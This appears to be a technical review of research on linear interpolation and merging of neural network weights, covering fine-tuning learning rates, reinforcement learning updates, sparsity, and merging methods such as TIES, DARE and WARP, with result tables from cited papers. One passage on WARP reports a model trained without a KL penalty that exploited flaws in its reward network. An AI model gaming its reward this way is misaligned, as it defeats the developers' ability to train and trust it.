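Older research on learning rates and interpolation concerns monotonic linear interpolation, in which training loss falls steadily along the straight line from random initial weights to trained ones. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe reported this pattern in 2014. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) showed that the pattern can be absent even when training succeeds.

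The table gives the percentage of the small image classifiers whose loss rose somewhere on the line. Adam is an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight (AdamW is a variant), and batch normalization rescales activations using averages over a batch. A dash means no network trained successfully.

| Learning rate | SGD, batch norm. | SGD, none | Adam, batch norm. | Adam, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
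| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 100 | – |
| 0.3 | 17 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1.0 | 83 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 3.0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |

The loss consistently fell along the interpolation path for networks that stayed close to their initial weights. High learning rates, Adam and batch normalization all increased the distance and the risk of failure. However, Adam may fail less often with language models than it did in this table, because most of its failures here occurred with batch normalization, which language models rarely use.

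Lucas and colleagues also proved that, with squared error, the loss must fall all the way along the line if the network ends at the right outputs and the path its outputs trace turns through less than 90 degrees in total. When the weights moved farther, this path generally turned more.

A line from random weights is a poor guide to a line from a base model. The random end has no abilities to lose, so a falling loss only shows that the network improves along the way. The loss could also fall on lines from unrelated random starts to the same trained network, even if barriers separated that network from other trained networks. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) attributes the flat stretch often seen near the random end to the network's biases (constants added in each layer), which outweigh the weights while those are still negligible. A pretrained model has no stage where its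 weights are negligible in this way.

In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) adapted the pretrained model CLIP to tasks such as reading house numbers. Along the line from the pretrained to the adapted weights, accuracy on the new task generally rose while accuracy on ImageNet fell. They suspect that interpolation fails less often in fine-tuning because people usually limit how far the weights move. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the distance, and they did not study large language models.

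### What is known at a billion parameters

No published study seems to vary the fine-tuning learning rate and measure interpolation or merging in a named language model with at least a billion parameters. When applied to aligned models, the claim that a moderate rate helps and an extreme one harms therefore relies on evidence from much smaller systems.

The closest result is in *CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where average accuracy after merging rose from 79.15% at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 81.30% at 0.00002, then fell to 80.67% at 0.00005. The main text does not name the model, but the scores resemble those of the paper's merges of RoBERTa, a small older language model. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score at the lowest rate to task vectors that overlap too much, but the separate models may instead have learned too little at that rate. The comparison does not include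 those models' individual accuracies.

Other studies of larger models did not test this. *CAMFT* (2026) merges versions of Llama-3.2-1B, but chooses the fine-tuning settings by how well each model performs on its own. *MergeBench* (2025) uses a learning rate of 0.00001 for models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and 0.00005 for those with 8 or 9 billion, so the effect of the rate cannot be separated from that of model size. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) varies the SFT learning rate, but only after merging.

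Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, varied the SFT learning rate for four models with a billion parameters each, but did not interpolate between the base and tuned models. They trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability even at the same SFT training loss, so a developer could not detect this damage from the loss alone. Their internal features had also turned further from the base model's.

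### Distance travelled or place reached

A high learning rate can affect interpolation by moving the weights farther or by leading training to a different kind of solution. Under Adam, the effect on distance is fairly direct, because each weight usually moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps can move a weight by about 0.01 if they all go in the same direction, but typically by only about 0.0003 if their directions are random. Longer training also adds distance, while the small updates typical of reinforcement learning limit it.

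Where the weights end up also matters. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found that in single training steps, feature drift grew in proportion to step size, while each further increase in step size reduced the loss by less. Large steps therefore caused more drift for the same improvement. They argue that distance is not a trivial explanation because all the runs reached the same loss. But runs with equal loss can still have moved different distances in weight space, so their comparison does not fully rule out distance as the explanation.

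Keeping models close to their starting point has helped merging only a little so far. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), a penalty that encouraged smaller steps improved merged image models by an average of 0.41 points of normalized accuracy. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that the base model's initial performance on the fine-tuning data predicted merging success well, while properties of the weights predicted it poorly. Both papers study merges of several models, where keeping each model closer to its starting point also leaves less change to combine.

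A cleaner test would be to train one base model at a high and a low learning rate, stop both runs at the same relative distance from the base, and measure the loss along the line from the base to each trained model. If the barriers were equal, distance would be the main cause. If the high-rate run had a higher barrier, its location in weight space would matter too.

What counts as a high rate also depends on the base model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found that models became more sensitive to small random weight changes as the learning rate fell during pretraining, and that later checkpoints forgot more at the same high SFT rates. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), 30-million-parameter models that had seen more pretraining text likewise lost more of their pretrained ability at a fixed fine-tuning rate. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*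 (2026) reports that a higher peak rate and a shorter final decay in pretraining reduced this kind of damage in 60-million-parameter models, even when they made the base model slightly worse.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion recommend the lowest SFT learning rate that does not hurt performance on the new task, but in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) a fixed small rate severely reduced what the model learned. That paper instead proposes smaller steps on batches with a high loss, where the risk of forgetting is greater, and larger steps as the model fits the new data better.

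## What changes after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning usually moves a model's weights less than SFT does, so the line back to the starting model is shorter and interpolation along it should be safer. Tests on models trained from a single starting model mostly agree with this, even after thousands of training steps. Studies that merge separately trained models disagree sharply. One found that reinforcement learning made merging much safer, but in another, merges of two models trained with reinforcement learning scored below the model they both started from.

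### Why the updates are small

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just generated, which researchers call on-policy data, whereas SFT uses a fixed dataset. The training program usually samples several answers to each problem, scores them and subtracts the average score from each. What remains is the answer's advantage, A. Leaving out refinements, one answer y to a prompt x changes the weights by

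ηA∇log p(y | x),

where η is the learning rate and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. SFT makes the same change with A = 1 for every example.

A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, and training on such tokens changes the weights only slightly. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is about a tenth as large for a token with probability 0.9 as for one with probability 0.01. Answers from other sources contain more low-probability tokens.

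*Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of task vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. The math vector had a length of 6.50 after SFT on a public dataset, 2.36 after SFT on answers sampled from the original model, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. The lengths for code and instruction following fell in the same order. The first drop suggests that on-policy data matter, provided both SFT runs used the same settings. The second drop is harder to interpret because the learning rate was also lower, at 0.000001 for reinforcement learning compared with 0.000005 for SFT. With an optimizer like Adam, a fivefold lower rate could by itself explain a threefold shorter update.

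Many recipes also include a KL penalty. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(p‖p₀),

where p₀ is a reference model, usually the starting one, and the KL divergence is the average of log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) over the trained model's own answers. A divergence of 2 means that the trained model typically gives its answers about e², or seven, times the probability that the reference gives them. A larger β holds the two models closer together. The penalty acts on the outputs, so it limits the distance between the weights only indirectly.

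### Does training leave most weights unchanged?

Reinforcement learning appears to leave about half or more of the weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared released models with their starting points. In seven models trained by reinforcement learning, 47% to 86% of the weights were unchanged. In six models it classes as SFT, 2% to 60% were unchanged, so the two ranges overlap.

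A weight counts as "unchanged" here if it differs by no more than 0.00001 between models stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight of that size by 0.00004, the change disappears when the developer saves the model. For any weight larger than about 0.002, the gaps are wider than the 0.00001 cutoff, so "unchanged" means only that any change was too small to survive rounding.

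Rounding could produce much of the apparent difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and SFT. Suppose two training runs each take a thousand Adam steps in random directions. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight typically moves by about 0.00003, which rounding usually erases for a weight of 0.02. At 0.000005, it moves by about 0.00016, which usually remains after rounding. Only the first run's changes would look sparse, even though both runs changed the same weights before rounding.

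When Wu and colleagues tracked two models through training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. This could happen if small changes accumulated until they crossed a rounding step, or if training gradually updated more of the weights. Comparing the 32-bit copies of the weights that training software often keeps would distinguish these explanations. The merging studies discussed here do not report such a comparison, so it is still unclear how much of the sparsity comes from rounding.

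### Matched models that merge well

Ren and colleagues trained specialists by SFT and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The five tasks were math, code, instruction following, logic puzzles about who is lying, and ranking documents. They merged the specialists in pairs and measured how much lower each merged model scored on each specialist's task than the specialist itself. The table shows these losses as percentages of the specialist's score, for simple averaging and for TIES.

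| Task | SFT, averaging | GRPO, averaging | SFT, TIES | GRPO, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 16 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Code | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Instruction following | 23 | 6.2 | 25 | 0 |
| Puzzles | 65 | 56 | 58 | 24 |
| Ranking | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Ren and colleagues report that GRPO models lose an average of 7.1% when merged with TIES, and SFT models lose 19%. The SFT loss should be about 23%, because the five SFT specialists average 65.1, not the 61.5 given in the paper. The advantage of reinforcement learning also appeared with two other algorithms and with base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters. On three tasks at 3 billion parameters, the SFT merges lost 17.6% and the GRPO merges lost 5.3%. At 24 billion, the SFT merges lost about 9% and the GRPO merges lost almost nothing.

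Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues gave the base model supervised training on math, code and instruction-following data. All the GRPO specialists therefore started with some skill in those areas, and merging could hardly remove skill they all shared. The SFT specialists had no such preparation, which makes the comparison uneven. Results were more mixed on puzzles and ranking, which the preparation did not cover. On puzzles, the GRPO merges did far better than the SFT merges with TIES and somewhat better with averaging. On ranking, they did no better with averaging and slightly worse with TIES.

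Another experiment tested whether the damage comes from the direction of the change or just its size. Ren and colleagues moved each specialist's weights toward the merged model, and separately by the same distance in a random direction. The random change did little harm to either kind of specialist. Moving toward the merged model hurt the SFT specialists but not the GRPO ones, so direction matters for the SFT models. But the GRPO models moved a much shorter distance in this test, and their updates might conflict just as badly if they were as long as the SFT updates.

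### Released models that merge badly

*Sparsity Curse* reaches the opposite conclusion. Wu and colleagues merged released models trained by RLVR, mostly for math. The table shows one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | 87.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | 90.8 | 80.1 |
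| Average of the weights | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7 | 54.3 |
| TIES | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| SAR-Merging | 86.6 | 70.8 |

The average probably gave the two models equal weight, which would make it the midpoint of the line between the two sibling models. It scores below both of them on both tests, which is a breakdown in the strict sense, and it also scores below the starting model. Averaging two other 7B pairs gave similar results on MATH.

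Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the geometry of the updates. The two models' task vectors were nearly perpendicular in each layer, and they interpret this as a sign that each training run had produced its own fragile shortcut to the right answers. When they projected the activations of two 1.5B models and their average onto two dimensions, the average fell in what they consider an unstable region between the parents. But one of the parents, which worked, was also outside a stable region by the same measure.

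Perpendicular updates are a weak explanation for the collapse. Task vectors oppose each other when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, neither cancels any of the other overall, and the midpoint is closer to the starting model than either parent is. The midpoint could still have a high loss if the loss landscape curves sharply there, but the right angle doesn't imply that. Sign conflicts don't explain the drop in performance well either. When Wu and colleagues merged a math model with a coding model, only 1.92% of the weights had conflicting signs. The parents solved 33% and 37% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python coding test, and the model made by averaging their weights solved 15%.

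Where the two updates to a weight have opposite signs, the proposed repair, SAR-Merging, keeps only the update from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It estimates sensitivity from squared gradients on a few example problems. Everywhere else, it adds the two updates. Then, among weights that only one model changed, it randomly drops a fifth of the smaller updates and enlarges the rest to compensate. The sensitivity step accounted for most of the benefit, since the score on MATH fell from 70.8 to 63.5 without it.

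The repaired model still scores slightly lower on MATH than the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning. The merged models from the other two 7B pairs also score slightly lower, at 68.5 and 68.6. SAR-Merging prevents most of the damage there, but it does not combine what the parent models learned.

### Updates that shrink when averaged

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi et al., 2026) offers a simpler explanation for poor merges. It studies three models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning: one for coding, one for using software tools and one for remembering long texts. The training changed only 3.2% of the coding model's weights, but 46.2% of the tool model's and 54.3% of the memory model's.

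If only one of N models changes a weight, averaging leaves 1/N of that change, because the other models contribute zero:

(1/N)(τ + 0 + … + 0) = τ/N.

Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test it, they added to the starting model only the changes that a single specialist had made. This brought significant gains on that specialist's tasks, with almost no harm to the other tasks. Reducing the changes to a third of their size removed much of the gain.

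Rounding could make the dilution worse, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this. If a specialist's weight differs from the starting value by a single bfloat16 step, saving the merged model in 16 bits rounds one third of that step to zero. Many small updates from reinforcement learning may be only one or two steps.

The repair, called RAM, averages a weight's changes only over the models that changed it and leaves changes made by a single model at full strength. A variant, RAM+, enlarges those single-model changes by the factor

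1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2),

where ρ is the number of weights a specialist changed in common with others, divided by the number it changed alone. For the coding model, 93.7% of the changes overlapped with another model's, so ρ is about 15 and the factor reaches its limit of 1.2. For the memory model, ρ is about 1.1 and the factor is 1.11.

On twelve tests, the starting model averaged 48.7, task arithmetic 58.3, TIES 60.0, RAM 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6. Using each specialist only on its own tests would give 64.4, so a single merged model did about as well as three separate ones. Even task arithmetic and TIES improved greatly on the starting model. The lead of RAM+ over RAM is less certain because Yuan and colleagues report the best result from several enlargement strengths on the same tests. Some tests are also small. RAM+ beat the specialist by 12.5 points on one tool test, but scores there move in steps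 of 1/24, so the gap is probably only three questions.

Ren and colleagues' puzzle results also fit dilution. Averaging two specialists adds half of each task vector to the starting weights, and the GRPO merges made this way scored 37.8 on puzzles. Task arithmetic, which they ran at a strength of 0.7, scored 60.7. If that strength applied to both vectors, task arithmetic moved the weights in the same combined direction as averaging, only farther. So the poor result from averaging came at least partly from keeping too little of each update.

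### Why do the results conflict?

| | Ren and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, 7B | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the models | Trained for the study | Released by different developers | Released by different developers |
| Common start | Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Tasks | Five different ones | Math for every model | Coding, tools, long texts |
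| Weights changed | 21% to 25% in three tasks | 14% to 53% | 3% to 54% |
| Result with TIES | Specialists' tasks lose 7.1% | Below the starting model on MATH | Well above the starting model on average |

The sparsity of the weight changes does not distinguish successful merges from failed ones. In the failed 7B pair, training had changed 14% of one model's weights and 23% of the other's, close to the range in Ren and colleagues' successful merges. Yuan and colleagues successfully merged one model with far fewer changed weights and two with far more.

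The difference in how the studies measure success isn't the main reason either. Ren and colleagues compare a merged model with the specialist for each task, while Wu and colleagues compare it with the mean score of two models trained for the same task. But averaging the weights of the failed pair lost 17% of the parents' mean score on MATH, while averaging the GRPO math specialists lost only 3.9%.

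Dilution could explain why a merged model improves less than its parents, but not why it scores below the model they were trained from. In the failed pair, merges that kept more of the updates did worse than simple averaging. Wu and colleagues also tried RAM, which scored 53.5 on MATH, almost ten points below simple averaging.

The shared starting model is a more promising explanation. Ren and colleagues started from a model that had gone through supervised training, and Yuan and colleagues started from an instruct model, so both models already had a settled way of answering. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so reinforcement learning had to teach its descendants how to present an answer as well as how to solve problems, and different developers may have used different prompts. Some of the mixtures' losses could therefore come from incorrectly formatted answers. This would not fully explain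 the losses in the 1.5B pairs, whose shared starting model already reasoned and answered questions.

Several scores in *Sparsity Curse* suggest problems with the evaluation. DeepCoder, one of the 1.5B models, scored 57.3% on MATH but 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K, which is unlikely to reflect its real ability at school arithmetic. Two different 1.5B pairs also have identical scores for simple averaging, 55.64 on GSM8K and 47.34 on MATH, which may be a copying error.

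The contrast with SFT is doubtful for a similar reason. The 7B SFT merge scored 71.9 on MATH, 13 points above its parents' mean, but that mean was low because one parent scored only 45.5. The other parent scored 71.5, almost the same as the merge. With 1.5B models, the SFT merge scored below its parents' mean on MATH with every method. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not find well-matched SFT and RLVR models.

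The failed merges may therefore reflect mismatched answer formats or length limits more than a loss barrier. This is a guess, and Wu and colleagues did not measure the loss. Measuring it on a fixed set of good solutions, at the midpoint and both endpoints, would be enough to check. Until then, Ren and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of the training method because it controls the models' histories, despite its unequal starts and learning rates.

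### Do the updates fade as training succeeds?

Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning limits its own effect. Once a model solves its problems reliably, its answers all earn the same reward, so the advantages vanish and the weights stop changing. SFT, they argue, keeps updating the weights just as strongly. If this is right, a long reinforcement learning run would add little to the distance between the base and aligned weights.

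Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves a problem with probability p. The average size of the advantage is then 2p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives 2√(p(1 − p)).

| Chance of solving the problem | Average advantage | After GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

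Both columns go to zero as the success rate p approaches 100%, but GRPO's updates shrink much more slowly. At p = 99%, they are still a fifth as strong as at p = 50%.

The proof assumes that the average reward reaches the best possible value, but even a long training run might not reach it. If the developer keeps adding problems that the model solves about half the time, the advantages stay large. Problems that the model never solves have no effect, since every answer earns zero reward, but they start to affect training once the model occasionally solves them. Some recipes also discard answers with zero advantage, so that each batch can contain only answers that still change the model.

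The argument is weakened further by its reliance on plain gradient descent. In Ren and colleagues' derivation, a smaller advantage means a proportionally smaller step, but Adam's steps stay about the same size even if all the gradients gradually shrink by half. The contrast with SFT is also too strong, because an SFT example's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict its tokens.

In the experiment, task vectors grew more slowly under reinforcement learning than under SFT over about 120 steps. The lower learning rate could have caused this, and 120 steps is too short to show whether updates shrink in a long run. In *Sparsity Curse*, the set of changed weights kept growing across PPO checkpoints, which gives no evidence that the weights stop changing.

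### Rewarded soups and WARP

Interpolation after reinforcement learning began with RLHF. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trains several copies of one model on different rewards, such as helpfulness and brevity, and mixes their weights:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with λ₁ + λ₂ + … = 1.

Changing the proportions in which the copies are mixed changes the compromise between the rewards without further training. The method relies on there being no serious barrier along the straight line between any two copies, and the mixtures produced a range of good compromises.

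Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used interpolation to balance reward against the KL divergence from the SFT model. They trained Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, against a network that predicts human preferences. Each round of WARP has the following steps:

1. Train two copies of the current model separately, with the prompts in a different order. The reference in each copy's KL penalty is a slowly updated average of that copy's own weights, so the penalty gradually lets it move away from the start.
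2. Merge the two copies by spherical interpolation of their task vectors, which keeps the merged vector as long as the originals.
3. Move most of the way back toward the round's starting model, keeping 30% of the merged change, and start the next round there.

The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular in WARP too, as in *Sparsity Curse*, but here merging raised the reward above that of either copy. This is strong evidence that a right angle between updates does not make merging fail. As calculated earlier, linear averaging keeps only 71% of the length of two such updates. Spherical interpolation instead gives

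0.71τ₁ + 0.71τ₂,

which points the same way as the average but is 1.41 times as long. It produced higher rewards than linear averaging, at a somewhat higher KL divergence. In effect, it corrects for dilution, and for two models it comes very close to task arithmetic at the strength of 0.7 that Ren and colleagues used.

Interpolating between the SFT model and the merged model also worked well. The reward stayed above the straight line between its values at the two ends, while the KL divergence was almost proportional to λ. The midpoint therefore kept more than half of the reward gain with no more than half of the divergence. Longer training, up to 9,000 steps, improved the trade-off between reward and divergence, and a smaller λ extended the improvement to models closer to the SFT model.

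WARP's repeated return keeps each line short. Suppose every round moves the model a distance d, and 0.3d remains after the return. The fifth round starts after four such moves, so its merged model is at most 2.2d from the SFT model, compared with up to 5d without any return. If successive rounds move in perpendicular directions, the distance is only about 1.17d. The five rounds ran 33,000 training steps in sequence, but the returns discarded most of the movement, so the rounds' success is weak evidence about one uninterrupted run of that length. The gains in human-style comparisons also stopped after the third round.

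### Long code training without a KL penalty

In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues used long runs without a KL penalty to train models to solve programming-contest problems. To earn a reward, some copies of an SFT model only had to pass tests with small inputs, which slow programs can also pass. Others also had to pass tests with larger inputs. The main models had 32 billion parameters and trained for 8,000 steps, or 4,000 if they worked in a computer terminal. A 7B version trained for 6,000.

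The two kinds of training led to different mixes of failures on hard problems. In three repeated 32B runs, models with a looser reward ran out of time or memory on 17.3% of attempts and gave wrong answers or crashed on 37.5%. With the strictest reward, models ran out of time or memory less often (8.7%) but gave wrong answers or crashed more often (49.0%). The overall success rates were similar.

Along the line from a loose-reward model to a strict-reward one, the first kind of failure gradually gave way to the second, while the share of solved problems stayed nearly flat. This held at both model sizes, with and without tools. For the 32B model with tools, the pattern continued past each end of the line for half the distance between the two models. Farther out, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. The stable range was narrower at 7B.

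Mixtures can solve different problems even when the success rate stays flat. Over a range of λ that extended beyond the two models, 24% of the hard problems were solvable at every λ, 28% at none, and 47% only at some. Still, neighboring mixtures shared more than 80% of their solved problems, so the change was gradual.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the difference between the two 32B models' weights was spread almost evenly over all but the first two of the 64 layers. Within a layer's weight matrices, the ten strongest directions explained only 10% to 19% of the squared difference. Reinforcement learning had made small but broad changes to these weights. The effect on behavior was more concentrated, since exchanging only the middle half of the layers reproduced the whole shift from slow programs to wrong ones, while the first and last quarters had almost no influence.

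These models also remained usable when the researchers joined the first layers of one to the last layers of the other. The joined models all solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems. The two models' layers were therefore still interchangeable, unlike those of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

The run lasted eight thousand steps, but the learning rate was only 0.00000014. Even if every Adam step moved a weight in the same direction, it would move about 0.0011 in total, roughly a ninth of the 0.01 calculated earlier for ordinary fine-tuning. If the steps went in random directions, it would move about 0.00001. The experiment shows that the sibling line can stay smooth after a long run without a KL penalty, but the small steps probably kept that line short.

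### From the start to successive checkpoints

To find out when interpolation between a starting model and the model trained from it fails, one would test successively later checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run. Ramé and colleagues come closest to this. Besides merging two copies, they interpolated between the SFT model and several checkpoints from a single run of up to 9,000 steps. This improved the trade-off considerably less than merging two copies did, but they report no collapse.

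This test is limited as evidence about breakdown. It measured only reward and KL divergence, so it could have missed a drop in an ability that neither reflects. The interpolation also started from an SFT model rather than the pretrained base model, so it did not cover the SFT stage. The training run used a KL penalty, and the result may not hold without one.

Ramé and colleagues trained one model with no KL penalty. Its reward rose very quickly, mostly because it learned to exploit flaws in the reward network, and they stopped the run after about 1,000 steps, when its KL divergence had reached 200. They do not report interpolating between this model and its starting point. Zheng and colleagues also trained without a penalty, and for much longer, but their published interpolations are between two trained models and do not include the SFT model they started from. Neither experiment therefore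 tests interpolation back to the starting model in the case where it is most likely to fail, when a model trained without a KL penalty has moved far from its start.

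## When do several updates cancel one another?

An aligned model's task vector is the sum of the changes from all its training stages. If two stages moved a weight in opposite directions, part of the change cancelled before interpolation. Merging separately trained models also adds up their updates, and most research on cancellation is about merging. Cancellation explains why some merged models lose skills, but it poorly explains a breakdown between a base model and the aligned model trained from it.

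### Interference at a single weight

Suppose three models trained from one ancestor changed the same weight by +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1. The average change is about +0.07, so averaging removes almost all of the two large changes. This is called interference, and *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023) distinguishes two causes. One is sign conflict, as between +0.6 and −0.5. The other is redundancy, where a small change that a model barely needs still pulls the average toward zero. Redundancy has the same effect as the signal dilution seen after reinforcement learning.

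The number of sign conflicts between two task vectors is a poor measure of how much they cancel overall. Two unrelated random vectors have opposite signs at about half of the weights but reinforce each other at the other half, so they are nearly perpendicular and their sum is longer than either. If two vectors have equal length, their sum has that same length when the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, and it is zero when the cosine is −1.

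### How TIES works

TIES merges task vectors in three steps:

1. Trim. In each model's task vector, keep the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. Average only the remaining changes with that sign, multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it to the ancestor.

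In the example, trimming removes the +0.1 if it is among the smaller changes in its own model. The remaining +0.6 and −0.5 add up to +0.1, so the elected sign is positive and the merged change is +0.6. Without trimming, the merged change would be +0.35, the average of +0.6 and +0.1.

TIES does not reconcile the two large changes. For the model that lowered the weight by 0.5, the merged weight is now 1.1 away from its trained value, compared with 0.57 under simple averaging. The method therefore assumes that large changes matter most, and that each model's sign wins the vote at enough of the weights that model depends on.

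Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on models that are small and old by current standards. The table gives average accuracy over each set of tasks. They tuned the merging strengths for task arithmetic and TIES on held-out data. For the T0-3B models, they trained only small vectors that rescale activations.

| Models | Separate models | Simple average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, 11 language tasks | 71.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
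| T5-Base, 7 language tasks | 82.8 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large, 7 language tasks | 88.8 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 90.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 image tasks | 94.2 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES did best among these merging methods but stayed well below the separate models. Sign conflicts became more common as the number of merged models rose from two to eleven, and they occurred even between models trained on the same task. But resolving them helped only modestly. Leaving out the sign election lowered performance by 1.4 points on T5-Base and 1.1 on T0-3B, while fixing the merging strength at 1 lowered it by 2.5 and 5.2 points.

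Signs appeared more important in another experiment, in which Yadav and colleagues trained a single T0-3B model on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its changes in place of the vote. The merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the separate models' score. So the trimmed changes contain enough information for a good merge, but finding the right signs required the joint training that merging is meant to avoid. Some simpler methods have since outperformed TIES, including plain interpolation between the Qwen3 models.

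### How DARE works

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced, thins out each task vector at random before merging. It drops each change δ with probability p and enlarges the survivors:

δ becomes δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise.

With a drop probability of p = 0.9, about one change in ten is kept and multiplied by ten. The average over many random draws is still δ, so the expected output of a linear layer stays the same. A method such as task arithmetic or TIES then merges the sparse vectors.

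At p = 0.9, the changes from two given models both survive at only 1% of the weights, so they rarely collide. But if task arithmetic does the merging, the expected merged change is the same as without DARE. The conflict is still present in what the layer computes, only spread over different weights. DARE also adds noise. For inputs xⱼ, the variance it adds to one output of a layer is

(p/(1 − p)) × Σ(δⱼxⱼ)².

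The variance factor p/(1 − p) is 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. DARE therefore relies on a model's changes being small and numerous enough that the noise from randomly dropping some of them doesn't matter.

Yu and colleagues found that this holds for light fine-tuning. Most models tolerated the loss of 90% of their changes, and a 70-billion-parameter math model tolerated 99%. Their counterexample is WizardCoder-Python-13B, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama, a model trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2. Many of WizardCoder's weights differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, and dropping 10% of the changes from Llama 2 cut its HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) also reports that DARE performs poorly when the changes are large or the drop rate is high.

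These methods can do more harm than the interference they target. When Yu and colleagues merged a 13B chat model with a coding model, task arithmetic gave 31.7% on HumanEval and TIES gave zero. Applying DARE before TIES raised the score to only 18.3%, half of the chat model's 36.6%. The researchers tried only two merging strengths, so better tuning might have improved the TIES results.

### Training stages inside one aligned model

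If s₁, s₂ and so on are the changes made by successive stages, interpolation scales them all by the same λ:

θ(λ) = θ_base + λs₁ + λs₂ + ….

Suppose SFT raises a weight by 0.6 and reinforcement learning later lowers it by 0.5. The net change is +0.1 in the aligned model and +0.05 in the halfway model. This cancellation does no damage at λ = 1, because reinforcement learning started from the SFT weights and trained the model with the cancellation in place. But when separate models are merged, no training has been done on the combined weights.

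Any problem must arise between the base and final models. The halfway model has half of the SFT change and half of the later correction, a combination that may never have occurred in training. A developer needs the SFT checkpoint, as well as the base and final models, to scale s₁ and s₂ separately, for example to keep all of the SFT change and half of the reinforcement learning change.

Sign conflict occurs between task vectors, so it cannot explain a failure on the line between base and aligned weights, which has only one. Wang, Ye and Yin (2026), in *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, report scores for three small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, that appear to come from merging each base model with its instruct version. Task arithmetic nearly reproduced the instruct scores, as it should with one task vector at full strength. Averaged over four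 tests, the equal mixture never scored below both the base and instruct models.

*GRRR* (2026) compares the SFT update with the update from the reinforcement learning that followed. The SFT update was much larger, and the two were nearly perpendicular or pointed slightly against each other, so the later update cancelled little of the earlier one. For example, if the later update is a tenth as long and the cosine is −0.1, it cancels 1% of the SFT update's length. The updates were more similar when SFT and reinforcement learning were each run separately from the same base, perhaps because a model that has had SFT doesn't need to learn the same things again.

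*ACLArena* (2026) studies successive rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base, first on math, then on search, online shopping and instruction following. The cosine between any two rounds' updates was within 0.004 of zero, while the total change after the later rounds had a cosine of only about 0.08 with the math update. If the updates are perpendicular, as these cosines suggest, the total still contains the whole math update, and the 0.08 means only that the total is about 12 times as long as that update. The paper instead interprets the 0.08 as later training rotating the math direction almost entirely away.

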